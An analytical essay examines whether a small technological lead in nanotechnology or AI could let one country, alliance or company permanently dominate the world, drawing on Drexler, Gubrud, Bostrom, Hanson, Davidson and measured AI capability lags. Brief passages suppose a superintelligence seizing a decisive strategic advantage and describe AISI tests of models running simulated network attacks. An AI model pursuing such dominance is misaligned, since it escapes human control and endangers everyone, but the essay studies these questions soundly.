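# Could One Civilisation's Technological Lead Let It Dominate All Others?

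## The claim that one side could leave all others behind

Some writers on technology and international security hold that the first state or group to develop certain technologies could permanently dominate all others, even with only a slight lead. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, argued that countries had survived being years behind their rivals in aircraft or missiles. But he thought a lag of a single day could be fatal once machines could copy themselves, or once artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work of engineers.

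Drexler's argument starts from what he called an assembler, a molecular-sized machine that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. With the right instructions and supplies, an assembler could build another assembler, making it part of a system he called a replicator. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his estimate of how fast a replicator might work. Its arms, tape readers, chemical processors and small computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, which Drexler raised to one billion to leave a margin for error. He assumed that it would handle a million atoms per second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A bacterium takes about as long under good conditions, whereas an ordinary factory takes years to build and does not produce more factories. The number of replicators would keep doubling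 at this rate for as long as materials and energy lasted, so a country that started a day late would face an opponent dozens of doublings ahead.

Replicators provide only productive capacity, so someone still has to design what they make. Drexler expected engineers to do much of this beforehand. Molecular parts obey known physics, so a team with good simulation software could design weapons years before anyone could build them, and the designs would become usable once the first assembler worked. He also expected AI systems to take over engineering design and work much faster than people. In an ordinary arms race, a laboratory breakthrough is followed by years of design, testing and factory construction, which give rivals time to respond. Drexler argued that most of this delay could disappear.

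Drexler also thought the winner could use nanomachines and AI systems to infiltrate, seize and govern a territory, which a bomb can only destroy. He observed that even a ruthless police force has no use for nuclear weapons, though it has plenty of use for listening devices and drugs.

Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes of a conversation with Drexler describe *Engines of Creation* as an attempt to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in the future and what does not. They distinguish the book from his later technical work, *Nanosystems*, and from the claims of other enthusiasts. No one has built an assembler like the one he described, so the figure of one thousand seconds is a design estimate, not a measurement. The AI part of the argument does not need assemblers, however. Any fully automated system of production could replicate itself, since it can produce more of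 its own equipment, although mines and conventional factories would do this far more slowly than molecular machines.

### Rivals who arrive together

That last observation comes from Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland who wrote the first extended reply to the idea of a single winner. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) accepted most of Drexler's claims about the technology. He granted that a nation with a sufficient lead could disarm every potential rival, perhaps with few casualties, but he thought it implausible that any nation would ever have so large a lead.

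Part of his reasoning was that the cost of reaching a technology rises steeply the earlier one wants it. A country that wanted to be a few years ahead would have to fund an enormous programme while most officials still doubted that the technology could work. Without a threat like the one that started the atomic bomb project, Gubrud expected the doubters to prevail, leaving researchers to justify their work through saleable products. An industry that grows this way is likely to grow in several countries at once. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the probable leaders and thought that Russia, China, India and Israel could join them. Because the cost falls steeply with time, a country too poor for a crash programme might also reach the technology not long after the ones that paid for it. If one nation did pull ahead through an all-out effort, he thought it would have at most a few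 years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented the rise of a competitor.

Gubrud also expected nuclear weapons to deter attack until nanotechnology was very refined, and even then he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large arsenal. He did not think the protection was permanent, because deep shelters dug by replicating machinery, cheap interceptors in almost any number and sabotage devices the size of small insects could eventually blunt a limited nuclear force. But these scenarios assume that the victim does not respond. A threatened nuclear power could add warheads and hide them better, or build weapons designed to spread radiation, to which nanoscale machines would probably be sensitive.

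The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. Gubrud wrote that several states would develop nanotechnology more or less simultaneously, but his reasoning suggests only that they would do so within perhaps a few years of each other. By his own estimate, each generation of replicators that a country misses puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces, and a generation might last fifteen minutes. At that rate, a gap of a few years could leave the laggard hopelessly behind. He did expect early replicators to be slower and to need special facilities such as vats of fluid, which would give followers some time. Otherwise, the laggard's safety in his account depends mostly on its nuclear arsenal and the leader's reluctance to act, and little on timing. He also thought that a confrontation between several equal powers would be unstable.

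Gubrud also complained that people who imagine future weapons tend to give them to one side only. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which the United States and its allies defeated Iraq with very small losses. Iraq had no allies, was outnumbered, and had technology a generation behind, so he thought its defeat gave no clue to how a war between rough equals would go. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, used the same war in 2024 to argue the opposite side. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses it to illustrate how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the ablest people, to let its owner do decades of military research in a short time. The two readings are compatible, because the war is evidence of what such a lead can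 do on the battlefield but not of whether anyone could gain one over a capable rival.

### What counts as domination

Most recent writers on the subject use the vocabulary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable [the leading AI project] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). The advantages may be technological or of other kinds, such as money, secrecy or a favourable position. The definition specifies the outcome but not how large a lead is needed to achieve it. Even a project a thousand times better at research than its competitors may not have a decisive advantage, because that depends on what the others can do to resist.

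Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online guide to Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. She adds that copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage if different parties across society controlled the copies, since only something that acts as a unit can dominate.

One side's lead could result in what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers more than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine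 or even a moral code that everyone had come to enforce. Some of these could arise by consent, without conquest. A decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology is one of several routes to a singleton, and Bostrom cited Drexler for that route.

Domination, the simpler idea behind these terms, is the ability to impose decisions on others who cannot effectively resist, whether or not anyone occupies their territory. Wealth does not give a country this ability, because others can decline its offers, however attractive. Prestige does not either. The United States gained a great deal of it by landing men on the Moon in 1969, but this gave it no power to give orders to the Soviet Union. Military superiority comes closer. When Gubrud wrote in 1997, the United States was spending nearly as much on its armed forces as the rest of the world combined, but it still had to deal with nuclear powers it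 could not disarm. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, describes two stronger positions that would also fall short of domination. In one, the United States could be sure of eventually defeating the whole BRICS group of states, which includes China and Russia, but only with sizable losses. In the other, it would have a privileged bargaining position but would still need to compromise.

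These distinctions have some practical importance because the claim has reached government. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, still found that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention. Mateusz objects that advocates of racing conflate several claims: that a technology conferring a decisive advantage is possible at all, that the United States could develop it soon, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is the best policy even after rivals respond. The last two concern value and policy. The claim that one side *could*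 leave all the others behind is narrower, but also has several parts.

### The argument in six premises

Two measures of being ahead appear in the argument. Lead time is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. The capability gap is the ratio between what the leader and a follower can do at the same moment, in output, weapons, research speed or some other stated quantity. With these terms the argument has six premises:

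1. A short lead time becomes a large capability gap.
2. The others do not catch up before the leader can act.
3. A large capability gap beats superior numbers.
4. The leader can turn victory into control.
5. Neither the leader's own restraint nor its rivals' action prevents this.
6. The control lasts.

If all six premises hold, a state or group that reached the technology months or even days before anyone else could dominate the rest permanently. Drexler's account of replicators and automated engineers supports the first premise, and his remarks about infiltrating and governing a territory support the fourth. Gubrud's reply mostly concerns the second and fifth.

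If a short lead does not grow into a large gap, a side with a very long head start might still dominate, as some industrial empires did, but nobody would have reason to fear losing everything because they were a month behind. The gap also has to be in something that affects the outcome. A firm whose software does research far faster than its competitors' may own no weapons, and it would need time to turn its discoveries into means of coercion.

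In a contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread through the world, and that a small group with a better technique will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined unless the technique outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a budget of one billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader replied that the team might only need to outmatch the armies in its way, not outproduce the world economy. Christiano answered that a thousandfold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His figures suit a small company better than a superpower, which would start with a far larger share of the world's resources and so need a much smaller jump.

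AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes, and then disputes, a more general form of the objection. On this view, growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, trade and theft will carry discoveries between them, and coalitions will form against whoever is in front. If the followers catch up in time, the likely outcome is Gubrud's world of several heavily armed powers. The leader remains a formidable state if they don't, but a coalition can hold it in check as long as there are enough followers to make up for being behind.

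A leader that could defeat all its rivals but not govern them could destroy them or threaten to. The losers might suffer a catastrophe, but they would obey only as far as that threat could reach. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the much stronger side failed to get the political result it wanted. Drexler would presumably answer that the United States had bombs and soldiers in those countries but lacked the tools of control he had in mind.

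Restraint by the leader or resistance by its rivals can stop a technological lead from turning into domination. A leader might hold back, as Gubrud expected of democratic politicians, but it would still be able to dominate its neighbours, and a later government might choose to. Grace reports that Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage, so this kind of restraint may depend on who or what is in charge. If the rivals act first, the result could be a negotiated settlement or a war, and the lead might never become large enough for domination.

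Bostrom thought that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Without that stability, the leader would have a possibly very large empire like those of the past, and others could outlast it.

The six premises depend on one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake. A very large gap would make it easier for the leader to overcome superior numbers and police the defeated. The leader could also use its superiority to keep others from catching up, as Bostrom noted, even if they would have drawn level in peacetime. Ignoring these links would understate the case. But the larger the gap rivals expect, and the faster they expect it to grow, the more reason they have to act before it opens, which counts against the case.

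## How a short lead in time becomes a large gap in capability

How much a month's lead is worth depends on how far the leader can grow in a month. Suppose two countries grow exponentially along the same path, but the follower starts later by a lead time L. If capability takes a time D to double, then after a time t the leader has C × 2^(t/D), where C is the level from which both started. The follower has C × 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the first expression by the second removes both C and t, which leaves:

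capability gap = 2^(L/D)

The gap, measured as a ratio, depends only on how many doubling times fit into the lead. It stays constant while both sides grow at the same rate, although the absolute difference between them keeps doubling.

At ordinary rates of economic growth, a short lead is worth very little. Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice the figure for 2000, which gives a doubling time of about 19 years. A country five years behind on that path would face a leader only 20 percent larger. Faster growth changes this quickly. A thousandfold gap takes ten doublings, so the lead that produces it shrinks from centuries to months:

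| Doubling time | Gap from a one-year lead | Lead needed for a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 | 300 years |
| 19 years | 1.04 | 190 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 10 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 10 months |

The formula assumes that both sides start from the same level. A follower that starts out eight times larger cancels three of the leader's doublings. A small group that takes the lead needs extra doublings to make up for its size. Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, which is about 13 doublings, or 13 months if productivity doubles every month. The formula also leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader and any tendency for growth to speed up with size.

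Drexler's replicator is the extreme case. At 1,000 seconds per copy, a one-day lead allows a little over 86 doublings, which creates a gap of a factor of about 10^26. Drexler's own illustration, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, stops earlier. One replicator in a bottle of chemicals becomes 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than a day the copies weigh a ton. Freitas and Merkle also describe a later Drexler design whose weight is known. From its figures, the copies would weigh a ton after about 18 hours and roughly 1.7 million tons after a full day. The replicators would have to build half of that in the last 17 minutes, and no plausible supply of purified chemicals could keep up. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that replicators of the later design sit in a special chemical bath and multiply until it runs out or someone signals them to do something else.

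The result is also extremely sensitive to the copying time, which is a guess. If each copy took 50 minutes instead of 17, the gap from a one-day lead would fall from 10^26 to under 500 million. If it took a day, the gap would be a factor of two. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) dropped the tiny replicator as needlessly complex and instead described a desktop factory that weighs 10 kilograms and can make 10 kilograms of products "in hours or less". If it could build a second factory in three hours, a one-day lead would give a gap of 256. At one hour per factory, the gap would be nearly 17 million.

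### When both sides reach the same limit

Limits set by raw materials, energy or the laws of physics will eventually stop any exponential growth. Suppose capability doubles every month, the follower starts three months late, and both sides must stop at 1,024 times their starting level.

| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
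| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 |
| 13 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

The gap opens during the first three months, when only the leader is growing. It stays at a factor of eight until the leader reaches the limit in month ten, and then it closes. The lead matters for at most 13 months, which is the three-month lead plus the ten months each side needs to reach the limit. Growth would probably slow before reaching a real limit, so the gap would begin to close earlier and more gradually than in the table.

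However long the lead, the gap cannot exceed the ratio between the limit and the starting level. If Drexler's two rivals had a ton of chemicals each, the leader would use up its supply after 18 hours. When the follower switched on its first replicator six hours later, the leader would have some 60 billion billion machines to the follower's one. But the follower would use up its own ton about 42 hours after the leader had started, and the two would then be equal. To get anything lasting from its lead, the leader would have to act before then, perhaps by seizing the follower's materials.

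The two sides may have different limits. If each can grow only as far as its own land, energy and minerals allow, the final gap is the ratio between their resources, regardless of who started first. A small country that pulled ahead of a large one could fall behind it again.

Turning capability into military force can also take longer than the window lasts. In the example with monthly doubling, a two-year arms programme would deliver its weapons almost a year after the gap had closed. Designing the weapons in advance, as Drexler expected, would leave more time to use them before the gap closed.

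### Why twice the output is not twice the power

A side with eight times the output might build eight times as many of the same missiles, or it might build something the other side cannot counter. Larger numbers help most in a long war of attrition, where each additional missile adds about as much as the one before. They help much less when the weaker side needs only a small force to deter an attack. If a hundred surviving warheads are enough for that, they still deter a rival that has eight hundred.

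A new capability can also matter a great deal when the gap in output is tiny. If one country learned to track every submarine its rival had at sea, those submarines would lose their main protection, even if the rival had almost as many shipyards and engineers. A ratio does not describe this advantage well, because only one side has the capability. The lead that matters is the time the rival needs to find a countermeasure, which could be shorter or longer than the time it needs to copy the invention. For example, it might find a way to hide its submarines long before it learned to track the leader's.

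Tests of AI systems in computer security give a small example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. An intruder who stops after a third of the steps does less than a third of the damage, and may do none. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, so even a complete run is weak evidence of what a model could do to a well-guarded target.

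The same problem appeared when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a benchmark built from real flaws in the Chrome browser. A model that is a few months behind on average can still lack the skill that matters in a particular contest.

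### What early starters gained from faster growth

Economic history gives some idea of how far doubling times can fall. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to two million years of world product, the total value of what people produce. His series has only 54 data points, and for most of the period he had to infer output from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence.

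Hanson treated history as a succession of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. One version of his model adds the modes together. He preferred the other version, in which a new mode can replace the old one or complement it.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, modes added together | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
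| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| A possible next mode | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The figures for industry differ because the preferred version treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still going on in 2000, when growth had not yet fully reached the faster rate. The last row assumes that the next acceleration would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. If capability doubled every two weeks, a one-year lead would allow 26 doublings, which is a 67 million-fold gap. A one-month lead would still produce only about a 4.5-fold gap.

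There are good reasons to treat the last row with caution. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days. If industry had lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the preferred version would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. It also has industry's faster rate taking over around 2020, yet world output took 19 years to double after 2000, longer than the 15 years Hanson gave for the economy of his own time. The preferred version, which makes the more dramatic forecast, also did worse than the simpler one when he fitted both only to data from before 1900. It forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century and the simpler one forecast 35-fold, against an actual figure of 37. A contributor to the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a mathematical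 paper on the subject, doubted that elaborate methods could show much more than ordinary argument when the data were so bad.

Hanson did not expect the next acceleration to let one group take over. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that first movers had gained less from each transition than from the one before. Everyone alive today seems to descend from a few thousand people at most who lived at one point in prehistory. The first farmers replaced their neighbours less completely. In Europe, Africa and Bali, incoming farmers seem to have supplied about 20 to 50 percent of the later population, and the rest came from locals who took up farming in time to survive. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of the people now alive descend from them. He concluded that starting the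 industrial revolution had multiplied Western Europeans' share of descendants by less than 2.5, although his percentages allow about 2.8.

Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* suggests three reasons why an early lead now displaces rivals less than it once did. Fewer generations now fit into a doubling time, so early starters have fewer generations in which to outbreed the rest. People have also become better at sharing information, which lets others adopt an innovation without being displaced by those who had it first. And competitors who depend on one another find it harder to displace each other. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected, but Western Europe as a whole gained more on the outside world.

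For the first of these causes, Hanson supposed that the lead might last for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If so, L shrinks along with D and the gap does not grow. A follower half a doubling time behind would have trailed by about 450 years in the farming era and would trail by a week if the doubling time were two weeks, but the gap would be 1.4-fold in both cases. To catch up within a week, the follower's copying and building would have to speed up as much as the leader's growth. This could happen if machines did the work on both sides, but it would be less likely if the follower still needed people to notice the breakthrough and raise the money for a response.

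One reader objected that the inequality that matters is in power, which the number of descendants measures poorly. This seems right, since a people can rule others without replacing them, and Hanson granted that Western Europe had gained more in output than in descendants. Another reader pointed out that neighbours could see how farms and factories worked, whereas a company can keep an AI program on its own servers. Hanson's trend is also based on a handful of transitions, some of them in the evolution of animals. The trend gives some reason to doubt that faster growth automatically favours whoever starts first, but we cannot use it to set an upper limit on the next lead.

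### The measured lead in AI

For AI, unlike molecular machines, researchers can estimate both L and D from existing systems. The most regular measurements compare closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score for general ability.

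For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by this comparison the open model was about five months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4, almost eight points higher, though the two models' margins of error overlap. The eight-point gap also cannot be converted into a ratio of capability, because nobody knows how much more work a model can do with each additional point.

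A doubling time has to come from another measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Using METR's results, AISI calculated in May 2026 that the length of tasks the best models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. With a lag of four months, the formula gives a gap of about a factor of two, so when the best closed model could reliably do a task that takes a person an hour, the best open model could reliably do one that takes about half an hour.

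More recent estimates of the lag vary, but they do not change the size of the result much. In July, AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a slightly longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The latest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The table combines these lags with AISI's doubling times of 4.2 months for software tasks and 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

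| Measurement | Lag | Doubling time used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 4.2 months | 1.9 |
| AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 months | 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Barry, cyber | 6 to 7 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 4.2 months | 1.7 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 4.2 months | 2.6 |

The cyber figures also show how a follower can get closer in time without getting closer in capability. Through most of 2025, AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind the leading models, and that November it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the leading models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. By July 2026 the lag had fallen to between four and seven months, but the estimated doubling time had also fallen, so the ratio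 was 1.8 to 2.8. The comparison is rough because AISI's two estimates of the doubling time draw on overlapping periods.

These gaps are only illustrations, because each combines a lag from one set of tests with a doubling time from another. The lags may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Doubling the lag squares the gap, so if Epoch AI's four-month lag were really eight months, the gap would rise from a factor of about two to nearly four. The article acknowledges that some of the difference between public and private results may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

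*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that a lag of this kind also measures only the past, namely how long ago a closed model passed the level that the open model has now reached. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier with an index score of 51, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. If the leaders have just made an unusually large jump, nobody can know how long the followers will take to repeat it. AISI gave the same warning about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

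The doubling times are uncertain too. AISI's cyber estimate for the longest tasks depends on six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Open and closed models are also not two rival powers, because a company's closest competitor may be another company with a closed model, only weeks behind. The leader may also have a stronger unreleased model, which would make its real lead longer than public tests can show. And a model that can handle tasks twice as long does not give its owner twice the research or twice the military strength, since those also depend on how many copies the owner can run and what it uses them for.

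If task length doubles every 4.2 months, as AISI estimates, a thousandfold gap would take a lead of three and a half years. For a four-month lead to produce the same gap, it would have to double every 12 days, about ten times faster. That is within the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that Hanson's preferred model gave for the doubling time of a new growth mode.

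## Whether the leader pulls away or the others catch up

A lead of a few months matters only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. The calculations so far have mostly held the lead time fixed, but followers can shorten it by copying, and the leader can try to stop them. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

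### When larger economies grow faster

Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot buy more workers in the same way. If AI and robots could do all human work, the country could spend its output on chips and robots that would produce more output. Some of the new AIs and robots would also do research that made the rest more productive. Davidson expects such feedback loops to cause superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

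He illustrates the effect with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In the equation, a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. If k is 0.01, t is measured in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger initially grows at 2 percent a year and the smaller at 1 percent.

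| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

If both countries had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. The larger country's output becomes infinite in year 50 under the equation, so real growth would have to slow before then.

The smaller country reaches an output of 2, where the larger one began, in year 50, and from there it would follow the same path. It stays 50 years behind, but the gap in output widens because the larger country's doubling time keeps shrinking. Davidson gives an example closer to present growth rates. A country whose output is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 percent a year. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's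 output 128 times as large.

The equation assumes that a country's own size determines how fast it grows. Large countries do not generally grow faster than small ones today, partly because companies everywhere use much the same technology and sell to one another. Most of Davidson's objections to his own argument concern these links between countries.

### How large the leader would have to be

Countries that trade can buy what they lack, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, their combined economy would start out three times as large as the American one. With k still at 0.01 and starting sizes of 3 and 1, their output would be 21 times the American figure by year 30, and the American share of world output would fall below 5 percent.

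A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can do without the rest of the world. Davidson doubts that the United States could reach that point by bargaining with the bloc's members one at a time, because its share would shrink if it refused a deal, leaving it little leverage. He adds that a century of trade has not given it a majority of world output.

AI itself might let the leader pull away. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and writes that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. He applies the eightfold rise to the ratio between a country's output and everyone else's, because multiplying the United States' 25 percent share by eight would give an impossible 200 percent. The United States' ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it 73 percent of world output. China, which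 produces about 20 percent, would reach two thirds. Britain's own ratio rose 8.6 times, from 1:99 to 8:92, so Davidson's figure is if anything slightly low.

The arithmetic is sound, but the historical comparison is weaker. Britain took 400 years to make this gain, more than half of them before the industrial revolution began. On average, its output grew only about half a percent a year faster than the rest of the world's. It ended the period with 8 percent of world output and with Germany and the United States as industrial rivals. A country with 1 percent of the world economy can outgrow the rest eightfold more easily than one that already has a quarter. But the United States would only need to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half of world output, and China would need to quadruple its own.

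An alliance could pass half without any such rise. Davidson adds up the approximate shares of the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), the United Kingdom (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and gets 50.5 percent, so losing any one member would put the alliance below half. His list leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, which would raise the total a little.

Even a bloc with a majority of world output would not make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a United States without access to them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would therefore keep more than half. Recovering from a threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles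 every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. He thinks a leader might accept this loss, or threaten to end trade to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

This reply assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and a break cuts its production to a quarter. The other countries can still trade among themselves, so they lose only half. The leader would then have about 43 percent of what remained and could no longer outgrow the rest. The break would also have to come late. Davidson puts the recent doubling time for national output at 30 years, and at that pace recovering from a threefold loss would take almost 48 years.

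### How technology reaches the followers

Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, whereas other countries can buy, study or steal it. During the twentieth century Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that already existed. Japan and South Korea came close to American output per person, but China has gone only part of the way and India remains far behind. Followers can catch up while the leader is still growing, but it took them decades and many have not managed it.

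AI companies reveal information that rivals can use simply by doing business. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers who pay for access to a model can use its output to train their own. A rival can study how a chip, phone or robot works by taking apart a single copy.

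To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to ban its own companies' profitable sales abroad or charge extra for them. Such sales benefit the buyer and the seller, but the buyer's country also learns something about how to make the product, and neither side pays for that knowledge. Restricting them would make the leading country poorer in the short run in return for a larger share of world output later.

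The leading country's companies would have strong reasons to resist limits on selling their technology abroad. In Davidson's example, the United States has abundant AI labour, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI companies compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, and their systems show German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in the same factories, so much of the new industry grows outside the United States. Competition between the AI companies might leave the Germans with most of the gains. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but the factories would still be in Germany.

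Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He does not think the United States is coordinated enough to do this now, and he expects many Americans to object to excluding other democracies from trade. That might change if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and economy. An alliance of democracies might also try this, aiming to outgrow only authoritarian states.

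Davidson's last objection is that an alliance would set a dangerous precedent by outgrowing the world. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a world in which no group tried it. Davidson replies that people take similar risks when they stage coups, and that AI might allow the members to make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on two other replies, that a common ideology might hold the bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

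The reply about government power does not apply to the alliance, because no single government rules it. By Davidson's figures, the United States would account for almost exactly half of the alliance's output, and would soon account for more than half if it also led in AI. It could then dominate its allies, after they had helped it dominate everyone else. If Japan or the EU saw this coming, they could demand a share of the technology as a condition of joining. That would make the alliance safer for them, but several countries would then have the technology.

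### Whether one company could outgrow the world

It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals, so diffusion would be less of a problem for a company. Davidson thinks the company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour, but it would still lack the factories and machines that turn designs into goods.

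Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. He therefore supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to multiply it before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital can double itself every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time. The table shows the results of slower doubling, assuming everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.

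| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 1.5 months | $64 trillion | 14% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

The company would start with a thousand times the budget of the billion-dollar team that Christiano had in mind, but it would still need to grow 400-fold to overtake the rest of the world. Even if it doubled every month, that would take all but about 11 days of its nine-month monopoly. Nine months is also longer than most current estimates of the lag between the best closed and open AI models.

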